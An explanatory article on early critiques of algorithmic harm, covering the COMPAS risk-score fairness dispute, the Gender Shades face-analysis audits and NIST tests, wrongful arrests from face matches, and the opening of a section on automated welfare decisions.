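# Early critics of AI harms and their disagreement with existential-risk framings

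## Criminal risk scores: the COMPAS dispute of 2016

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant or prisoner is to commit another crime. Its maker is Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that the program's errors affected Black and white defendants unequally. Northpointe analysed the same records and replied that its scores worked equally well for both groups. The dispute did much to start research on algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how well or how favourably a system treats different groups. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) lists ProPublica's investigation among the events that propelled the field.

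### What the scores were and how courts used them

A COMPAS report draws on a person's criminal file and an interview. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes the risk part as a chart with three bars, each running from one to ten, for reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. A separate part lists needs, such as housing, work and treatment for drug use. The risk scores come from comparing a person with a group of people who have similar histories, so a nine describes the group's risk and doesn't give a specific probability that the individual will reoffend.

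The questionnaire has 137 items. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that began the dispute, cites questions about whether a parent ever went to prison, how many friends take drugs, and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. The questionnaire does not ask about race. Northpointe, under its new name equivant, later objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the items concern needs and play no part in the risk score. Outsiders cannot check how much each remaining item counts, because the company treats the weights as a trade secret.

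Probation and parole departments were the first to use such tools, to decide what supervision and treatment an offender should get. Tim Brennan, the statistician who designed COMPAS with a jail official named Dave Wells, testified that he had at first wanted to keep it out of the courts but had "gradually softened". By 2016, judges in nine states were receiving risk assessments from various tools at sentencing. In Broward County, Florida, where jails were overcrowded, the sheriff's office began giving judges COMPAS scores in 2008 to help them identify defendants they could safely release before trial.

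A higher court considered the use of risk scores in sentencing after Eric Loomis was sentenced in Wisconsin in 2013. Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". But the report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether a person should go to prison. Loomis argued on appeal that he could not contest the formula behind the scores because he could not see it.

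In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It held that a judge may consider the score as long as it does not determine the sentence, and the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. But the court also required every presentence report with COMPAS scores to include written warnings that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk, and that such tools need constant checking as populations change. The studies the court cited included ProPublica's analysis, which was then less than two months old.

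### ProPublica's count

*Machine Bias* opens with two arrests in Broward County. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, had picked up a child's bicycle in the street with a friend and dropped it when the owner's mother shouted. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Prater low risk. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

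Two cases could not establish the program's error rates, so the reporters analysed a larger set of scores from Broward. They chose it because it was a large county that used the scores before trial, in a state with strong open-records laws. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to public criminal records and looked for a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. A check of 400 matches found errors in 3.75 per cent. They had a full two years of follow-up for 7,214 people. COMPAS labels scores of one to four low, five to seven medium and eight to ten high. The reporters grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" because,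 according to Northpointe's guide, supervising agencies take more interest in both than in low scores.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, scored higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, scored higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share scored higher risk among those with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
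| Share scored low among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share with a new arrest among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of the white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants had more often been mistakenly rated low risk, with nearly half receiving a low score.

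Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. ProPublica fitted a regression, a statistical model that separates the contributions of several factors, and found that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with the same prior crimes and the same later record. This remaining gap could have arisen without race as a hidden input, because the regression left out much of what the questionnaire asks about, and a formula that counts unemployment will raise the scores of any group with more unemployment. Brennan told the reporters that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that "accuracy goes down" when a designer omits them.

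### Northpointe's reply

In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias. Its main complaint was that ProPublica had neglected the base rate, the share of each group who go on to reoffend, which in the Broward data was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Northpointe held that a judge needs to know how reliable a label is, and the labels were similarly reliable for both groups. Of the defendants marked higher risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest. ProPublica's own figures also showed that the program ranked people by risk about equally well within each group, with a score of 62.3 per cent for Black defendants and 62.5 per cent for white defendants, where 50 per cent would be guesswork.

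Northpointe also objected that ProPublica should not have set the cutoff between low and medium scores. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that the disparity grew when only high scores counted as a flag. Among defendants with no new arrest, 16 per cent of Black defendants were then flagged, compared with 5 per cent of white defendants.

ProPublica also gave a weaker answer based on the likelihood ratio, which divides the share flagged among reoffenders by the share flagged among everyone else. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and from this ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59 per cent of higher-scoring white defendants reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of higher-scoring Black defendants. The likelihood ratio is calculated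 from the two error rates and omits the base rate, so it cannot by itself give the chance that a flagged person will reoffend.

### Why both could be right

Four quantities are enough to see what happened. Call a person "flagged" if the score is above the cut-off.

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share flagged among those who do not reoffend.
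- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share not flagged among those who do reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share who reoffend among those flagged.

ProPublica compared false positive and false negative rates. Northpointe compared predictive values. Each is a reasonable thing to want equal between groups, and simple counting ties them together. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them correctly. If a share PPV of all flags are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels. The result is the identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used to explain the dispute, in the paper cited here as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

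FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people differ only in their base rates of reoffending. The program has a PPV of 0.6 for both groups, so it is equally good for both by Northpointe's standard. It also misses the same share of reoffenders in each group, with an FNR of 0.4.

In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The program flags 300 of them and misses 200. Since six flags in ten are correct, it flags 500 people in all, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are among the 500 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40 per cent.

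In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The program flags 180 of them and misses 120. By the same reasoning, it flags 300 people in total, 120 of them wrongly. Since 700 people in the group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is about 17 per cent.

A law-abiding member of the first group is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, though a flag predicts reoffending equally well in both groups and nobody has tampered with the program. The Broward figures show much the same pattern. Putting the white defendants' base rate into the formula, while keeping the Black defendants' predictive value and false negative rate, lowers the false positive rate from 45 to about 27 per cent, most of the way to the 23 per cent ProPublica found for white defendants. The rest of the gap arises mainly because the program missed a higher share of white reoffenders.

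Changing the cut-off would not have solved the problem with COMPAS. Chouldechova points out that at any cut-off where two groups have equal predictive values but different base rates, their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, about scores that are probabilities with no cut-off. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent risk reoffend. People who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do. All three conditions can hold together only if the two groups have equal rates of reoffending or the program predicts perfectly.

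A short argument shows why. Let x be the average score of those who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If two groups share the same x and y but have different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that all three conditions can nearly hold only when one of the two exceptions nearly holds. The proof does not depend on a computer, so a judge who estimated risks by instinct would face the same conflict.

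### Which mistakes to even out

A decade later, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still concludes that "both were right". This is correct as arithmetic, but it doesn't settle what a court should do. Chouldechova lists three options. The first keeps predictive values equal and equalises false positive rates by letting false negative rates differ. In Broward, the program would then have to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffend, up from 28 per cent. The second keeps predictive values equal and equalises false negative rates, but false positive rates still differ. The third gives up equal predictive values so that both error rates can be equalised, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. She thinks this may be the best option in some cases, but it means that two people with the same score can get different labels because of their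 race, which calibration was supposed to make unnecessary.

The choice depends on what a wrong label does to people. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives anyone flagged the longest sentence the guidelines allow and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the group with more false positives receives an average extra penalty equal to the gap between the longest and shortest sentences times the difference in false positive rates. With Broward's rates and a twelve-month gap, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average. If a flag instead leads to drug treatment or help finding work, the wrongly flagged person benefits, and the people who could complain of unfairness are those the program passed over. COMPAS was designed with treatment in mind, but the same error rates became harder to defend when it was moved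 into settings where a high score could lead to incarceration.

However, released offenders may harm other people. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. Anyone who accepts such a ratio will tolerate many false positives, though the ratio does not explain why one racial group should bear more of them. Defenders of the scores also compare them with the alternative, which is judges' own assessments. Judges have biases too, and a large literature finds statistical instruments more accurate on average than professional judgement. When Virginia introduced its own risk tool for non-violent offenders, judges used it to divert nearly half of them from prison. The identity determines only which combinations of errors are possible, and choosing among them requires deciding whose mistaken treatment matters more.

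### Rearrest as a measure of crime

Both sides of the dispute used new arrests to measure reoffending. Neither had a better measure, but police do not arrest everyone who offends, and they look for crime more closely in some places than in others. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that put police clearance rates at 46 per cent for violent crimes and 19.4 per cent for property crimes. Some people recorded in the Broward data as having no new arrest must have reoffended without being caught.

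*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examines how far arrest records can differ from behaviour. It is a study of predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Kristian Lum and William Isaac built a statistical copy of the population of Oakland, California, and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was roughly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

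Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor of such software, on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The algorithm had no data on race, which the company has presented as a safeguard against civil rights violations, but in a segregated city the location of past arrests carries much of the same information. In a further simulation, they assumed that patrols sent to a place would find 20 per cent more crime there, and fed those crimes back into the algorithm. Its forecasts concentrated increasingly on the places it had already picked.

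The study demonstrates a mechanism, but its reach is limited. It used no predictions from a police force's actual deployment, as The Markup (2021) notes, and the 20 per cent was an assumption. Lum's summary, HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), adds that the estimates are based on the assumption that people commit drug crimes where they live. Drug offences are also a favourable case for the argument, because finding them depends so much on where officers choose to look. Victims report many other crimes, and Lum and Isaac say that the balance between police-driven and community-driven bias is unknown and probably differs by type of crime. So one cannot apply the Oakland figures to Broward County's rearrests, which cover offences of every kind.

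The two groups of 1,000 show how this mechanism could affect the COMPAS argument. If 600 people in each group really reoffend, but police catch 500 of them in the first group and 300 in the second, the recorded base rates are 50 and 30 per cent, as in the worked example. The difference between them reflects policing alone. A program with equal predictive value on those records would look fair by Northpointe's standard but underestimate the second group's risk. The same problem arose in health care software that used spending on patients to measure how ill they were.

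In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) estimate that Black defendants in ProPublica's data get risk scores 12 to 19 per cent higher than people with similar other recorded characteristics. They also find that common statistical models trained on the data increase its existing bias. People often object that correcting such scores reduces accuracy and therefore public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this accuracy measures how well a program predicts arrests, and that a correction that makes it worse at predicting arrests may leave it no worse, or even better, at predicting crime.

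That answer removes an easy argument against fairness corrections, but it is less decisive as an argument for them. The estimate of 12 to 19 per cent is causal only if the recorded characteristics capture every relevant difference between the people compared. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves say that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. Without data on who commits crimes, it is as hard to prove that a corrected score is more accurate as it is to prove that the original is.

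### What came of the warning

Courts and parole boards across the United States were still using risk scores in 2026 for bail, parole and sometimes sentencing, according to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) reports that the use of machine learning for such decisions is growing. The rules differ by state. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court surveyed them in 2016, Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment, while Idaho and several other states only allowed it. Wisconsin itself adopted the written cautions, which allow judges to use the score without the formula being disclosed.

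Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment is already based on verifiable facts.

American cities resisted predictive policing more than they resisted courtroom scores. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in the spring of 2020 after years of local opposition, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Santa Cruz became the first US city to ban the technology that June, and Oakland, the city in Lum and Isaac's study, banned it in January 2021.

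ProPublica's case owed much of its strength to the evidence available. COMPAS was in daily use, the county had a record of every score, and two years later anyone could look up who had been arrested. ProPublica published its data and calculations, so Northpointe, Chouldechova and many others could count the same errors themselves and argue about what they meant rather than whether they existed.

Borden and her friend Sade Jones, who had never been arrested before, spent two nights in jail after a judge raised the recommended bond from nothing to $1,000 each. Even in this case, it was hard to show that the scores had caused harm. The judge could not remember whether they had influenced him. Across the county, people with higher scores were detained only slightly longer, and poverty might explain the difference equally well.

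Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, called them "about as bad as it could be" and imposed two years in state prison. After Brennan testified that he did not like the idea of a sentence based on COMPAS alone, the judge cut the term to eighteen months and said he would probably have given that sentence if he had never seen the scores.

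## Face recognition: the Gender Shades audit and what followed

ProPublica could check COMPAS against public records, but outsiders had no such records for software that analyses faces. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist then at Microsoft, so built their own test. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how often three commercial programs got a person's gender wrong. The error rate reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Campaigners soon cited the study to oppose police use of face recognition, a different task from the one it tested.

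A gender classifier takes a single photo and outputs "male" or "female". Face recognition compares photos by turning each face into a list of numbers and reporting a match if the similarity between two lists passes a threshold. One-to-one recognition can check whether a traveller is the person in the passport. One-to-many recognition searches a whole database for a face, and police use it to identify someone in a security video.

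### Testing the gender classifiers

Buolamwini had noticed as a student that face-detection software often missed her dark-skinned face. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) reports that a later project, a mirror meant to lay a celebrity's face over the viewer's, worked for her only when she put on a white Halloween mask.

The existing test sets were of little use for measuring how common such failures were. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the people in two of them, Adience and IJB-A, by skin type. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2 per cent of Adience and 79.6 per cent of IJB-A, which the US government had released as a geographically diverse collection. Only 4.4 per cent of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

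Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set of photos, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six parliaments had a high share of women, and the countries' populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. The portraits were an easy test because the sitters face the camera in good light, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photos.

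Gender Shades labeled the portraits by skin type instead of race, because people who count as Black in the United States have many different skin tones and racial categories vary from country to country. It used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest, and which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. A surgical dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels. Because labels judged from a photo can easily be off by one type, the paper grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker". It took gender from names, titles and appearance, and used two categories because the programs did.

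In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which belongs to the Chinese company Megvii. They wanted a Chinese product because earlier research had found that Asian and Western recognition systems each did better on their own populations.

| | Share of the benchmark | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
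| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5 per cent for darker-skinned people as a whole but made almost no mistakes on darker-skinned men. If the results had been broken down only by skin type, they would have suggested a general problem with dark skin.

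The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, so poor photos might have caused the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included people of both skin types. On these, Microsoft's program made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women. That makes photo quality an unlikely explanation. Because none of the companies disclosed its training data, Buolamwini and Gebru could not tell whether the errors came from skin colour itself or from facial shapes and ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training photos.

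### How an average hid the gap

Microsoft could truthfully have advertised 93.7 per cent accuracy on this benchmark. An overall error rate is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by how many people from each group are in the test:

0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3 per cent

A buyer who sees only Microsoft's overall error rate of 6.3 per cent cannot tell that darker-skinned women account for about 70 per cent of the mistakes. The overall rate also depends on who is in the test. In the IJB-A benchmark, 59.4 per cent of the people are lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's program had the same error rate for each group there, its overall rate would fall from 6.3 to about 2.2 per cent, even though it was no more accurate for any group.

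### The follow-up audit and Amazon's objections

The three companies received the results in December 2017, several weeks before the press did, and all released new versions within seven months. Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 to 1.5 points for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++. IBM halved its gap, but it was still 16.7 points.

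Overall accuracy rose as well. In the COMPAS dispute, making one type of error more equal between groups made another type less equal, because nobody can predict crime perfectly. A program that labels portraits can be nearly perfect, so the companies could improve it for one group without making it worse for another.

The follow-up also covered two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 per cent, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. The contrast with the named companies suggests that public naming prompted their repairs, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too. The named companies could also have tuned their programs to this benchmark, since anyone could collect the same portraits from the parliaments' websites.

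IBM published its own error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.5 per cent, whereas the auditors had found 17 per cent. IBM counted only answers to which the software assigned a confidence of at least 99 per cent.

Amazon also based part of its defence on confidence thresholds. Matt Wood, a general manager for AI at its cloud division, told VentureBeat that the audit had not stated its threshold, that Amazon had since updated the product, Rekognition, and that nobody can judge face recognition by testing gender classification. Amazon's own test compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces at a threshold of 99 per cent and produced no false matches.

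Wood was right that the two tasks differ. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, complained that virtually all coverage of the audit confused them. The confusion persisted in The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an interview with Gebru. Julia Angwin, who had worked on ProPublica's COMPAS investigation, introduced it by describing Gender Shades as a study of software that fails to identify women of colour.

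Amazon's other objections were weaker. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* sets out Buolamwini's answers. Some customers still used old versions, and she asked how many had adopted the new one. Amazon had not disclosed who was in its own test, so nobody could check it for bias. Police can use gender labels to narrow a search, so errors in those labels matter to policing even if they do not measure the accuracy of face recognition. As for the threshold, a sheriff's office that used Rekognition told a reporter, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later added that it treated matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

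### What the government's tests found

In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of face recognition algorithms. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. They noted that people had widely cited studies of gender classification as evidence against recognition algorithms, though those studies had not examined recognition algorithms.

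They counted false positives, where the software matches photos of two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two photos of the same person. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. On immigration application photos, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, though some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. Women had higher rates than men. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three, and on mugshots they were lowest for Black people and white people. So on mugshots of Black people, the software's typical fault was matching two different people, not missing a true match.

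NIST also ran one-to-many searches on 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found higher false positive rates for Black women, though not with every algorithm. A few algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, and the algorithms that treated groups most evenly were also among the most accurate.

A large ratio between two groups' false match rates can be harmless when both rates are tiny and the software makes only one comparison, as it does when someone unlocks a phone. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1 per cent for any demographic group. But a search compares a face with every photo in the database. At a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, searching 1.6 million mugshots would produce about 1,600 false matches. Searches therefore need a far stricter threshold,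 and at that threshold a hundredfold difference between groups can decide whose name comes up.

Many police investigations use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, however poor the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, all 50 are innocent, and the top candidate is the one who looks most like the culprit. Grother and colleagues conclude that differences in the algorithm's false positive rates do not matter in such searches, because a search for anyone missing from the database returns only false candidates. The result depends on the person who reviews the list, and Grother and colleagues cite research that found people's ability to compare faces varies and is often poor.

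### Wrongful arrests

Buolamwini and Gebru warned in 2018 that a confident but mistaken match from security footage could lead to a false accusation. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop, after software wrongly matched a still from the shop's video with his driving-licence photo. It was the first publicly known arrest in the United States to result from a false face match. The American Civil Liberties Union reached a settlement with the city in 2024. Detroit's police may no longer arrest someone because of a face match alone, or because of a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

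The rule about line-ups matters because a line-up can look like independent evidence when it is not. The software has already selected someone who resembles the culprit, so a witness who saw the culprit may well pick the same face. Robert Dillon's case followed this pattern. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, police in Jacksonville Beach ran a face recognition search on grainy surveillance photos of a man who had tried to lure a girl at a restaurant, and an employee picked Dillon from a line-up. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, and licence-plate scans had not recorded his car near the scene. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) alleges that the police concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime.

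Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours in 2023. In July 2025 US marshals arrested a 50-year-old Tennessee woman at gunpoint while she was looking after four young children. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she spent six months in jail and is seeking $10 million from the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective. Her complaint alleges that the police treated the facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

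The ACLU knew of 15 such arrests in the United States by June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reported at least nine by March and called the errors "as much human as machine". Both numbers are minimums, because an arrested person may never learn that a face search led to the arrest. There is also no reliable count of searches, so how often they go wrong can't be calculated.

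In 2024 the ACLU knew of seven cases, and nearly all the people arrested were Black. That fits NIST's finding of more false positives for Black faces, but seven cases cannot show how much of the disparity came from the algorithms' errors and how much from police practice. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an earlier investigation that found police were more likely to stop Black Americans and run face searches on them. Even an algorithm with equal error rates across races would then lead to more false accusations against Black people.

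### Pledges, bans and court rulings

San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition in May 2019, and Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, soon did the same. Companies followed in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon barred police from using its product for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell to police until there was a federal law regulating the technology.

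These promises affected policing less than the companies' size suggests. Detroit had bought its system from a specialist supplier, DataWorks Plus, and pledges by Amazon, IBM and Microsoft could not stop such firms from selling to police. City bans likewise do not bind federal agencies.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as looking for missing people, preventing an imminent terrorist attack and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. It also bans companies and governments from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or camera footage. But it permits searches of recorded video under certain conditions, and such searches led to the American arrests.

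American courts have begun to address how police use face recognition matches. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud at a bank he had not been in. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not yet gone to trial. Osorio alleges that the department's policy already treated matches only as leads, which would mean the written rule did not prevent his arrest.

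The technology has become more accurate and more widely used. In NIST's continuing tests, the best algorithms miss the right person in well under 1 per cent of searches through millions of good-quality mugshots. Those results are a poor guide to accuracy on a grainy still like the one in Dillon's case. Since 2025, US immigration officers have used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to scan faces in the street and search government databases. These officers have to act within minutes, which leaves little time to look for other evidence.

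### Repair or refusal

Gender Shades reads as an argument for improving the technology. It asks companies to test on balanced data, publish error rates for each group and close the gaps. By May 2019 Buolamwini was also arguing that accuracy was not enough. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she told a congressional committee that authoritarian governments, advertisers and personal enemies could abuse the technology "regardless of accuracy", and asked for a moratorium on police adoption until suitable rules were in place.

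One of her examples shows how greater accuracy can make a harm worse. Reporters had found that IBM developed tools that let New York police search video for people by skin tone. Correcting errors in such a program would make it more effective for racial profiling. In another of her examples, 134 tenants in Brooklyn, most of them people of colour, opposed a face recognition lock on their building. They objected that the landlord had not asked how well the system worked for people like them. They also objected that he had not obtained their consent, a problem that better software would not have solved.

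Efforts to fix bias in face recognition can cause other harms. To make its software fairer, IBM assembled a more diverse set of training photos from Flickr, but the people pictured had never agreed to have their photos used to train face recognition.

Some critics wanted to go further than a conditional moratorium. Meredith Whittaker, then of the AI Now Institute, a research group on the social effects of AI, told the House Oversight Committee in January 2020 that it was time to halt face recognition in sensitive social and political settings. She feared that weak technical standards would provide "checkbox certification", letting vendors call a product fair however customers used it. She called the technology an "existential threat to democracy and liberty", meaning a loss of political freedom rather than human extinction.

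Other critics wanted something between fixing face recognition and rejecting it. Buolamwini and three colleagues proposed a federal office, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, that would sort uses of the technology into categories, according to the Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded. In 2019, at least 25 AI researchers asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology*. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who later became a leading voice on extinction risk.

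Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, favoured regulation but thought that a ban on all government use would be "cruel in its humanitarian effect". He cited a search for missing children in New Delhi, though Delhi's High Court had questioned how well that project worked. A stronger argument for repairing face recognition systems is that, where they are not banned, people will encounter them anyway, at borders and in passport offices as well as in police stations. A New Zealand man of Asian descent, for example, needed accurate software when his passport photo was rejected because the program misclassified his eyes as closed.

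Which side is right depends on how face recognition is used. Better accuracy helps when the harm comes from mistaken identity, though the arrests suggest that requiring police to find other evidence would help more. Other uses, such as a government tracking protesters, harm people by identifying them at all. Greater accuracy makes that harm worse, and an audit of error rates cannot detect it.

The audit's clearest success was with the products it named, which improved within months. IBM halved its error rate for darker-skinned women after the first audit, then withdrew the product two years later. The audit also gave campaigners an easily understood result, which shareholders, civil rights groups and members of Congress cited in their letters. But it did not require any company to test its next product. Gebru, who by 2022 had left Google in a dispute over another paper, told The Markup that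 "we can write all the papers we want" but little would change without regulation, and that companies should have to prove they had assessed the effects of their systems.

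## Automated decisions in welfare and health care

Governments and health systems use software to choose which benefit claims to check, how much people owe and which patients get extra help. In the Netherlands, a risk model helped select parents whom the tax authority then wrongly treated as fraudsters. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayments that people did not owe. In the United States, a program meant to find patients with the greatest needs passed over many sick Black patients. Buolamwini and Gebru could count a face program's errors because its task was clear, but in these three cases much of the harm came from the choice of what to calculate and from what officials did with the result.

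### Eubanks's warning

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks published *Automating Inequality* in January 2018, before the Dutch scandal became widely known and while Robodebt was running. She had interviewed people affected by three American systems. In Indiana, the state handed much of its welfare administration to a group of companies led by IBM, and in the first three years it denied more than a million applications, 54 per cent more than in the previous three years. The system recorded a missing document or a missed appointment as a "failure to cooperate". Omega Young lost her health coverage this way after missing an appointment while she was in hospital with cancer, and her appeal succeeded the day after she died.

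Eubanks also studied a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores children reported to a child abuse hotline. Proven abuse is too rare in the data to predict well, so the designers had it predict stand-ins for abuse, such as whether someone would report the family again. The county's data came largely from public services, which poor families use more, so Eubanks argued that the tool treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting. The county disputed her account.

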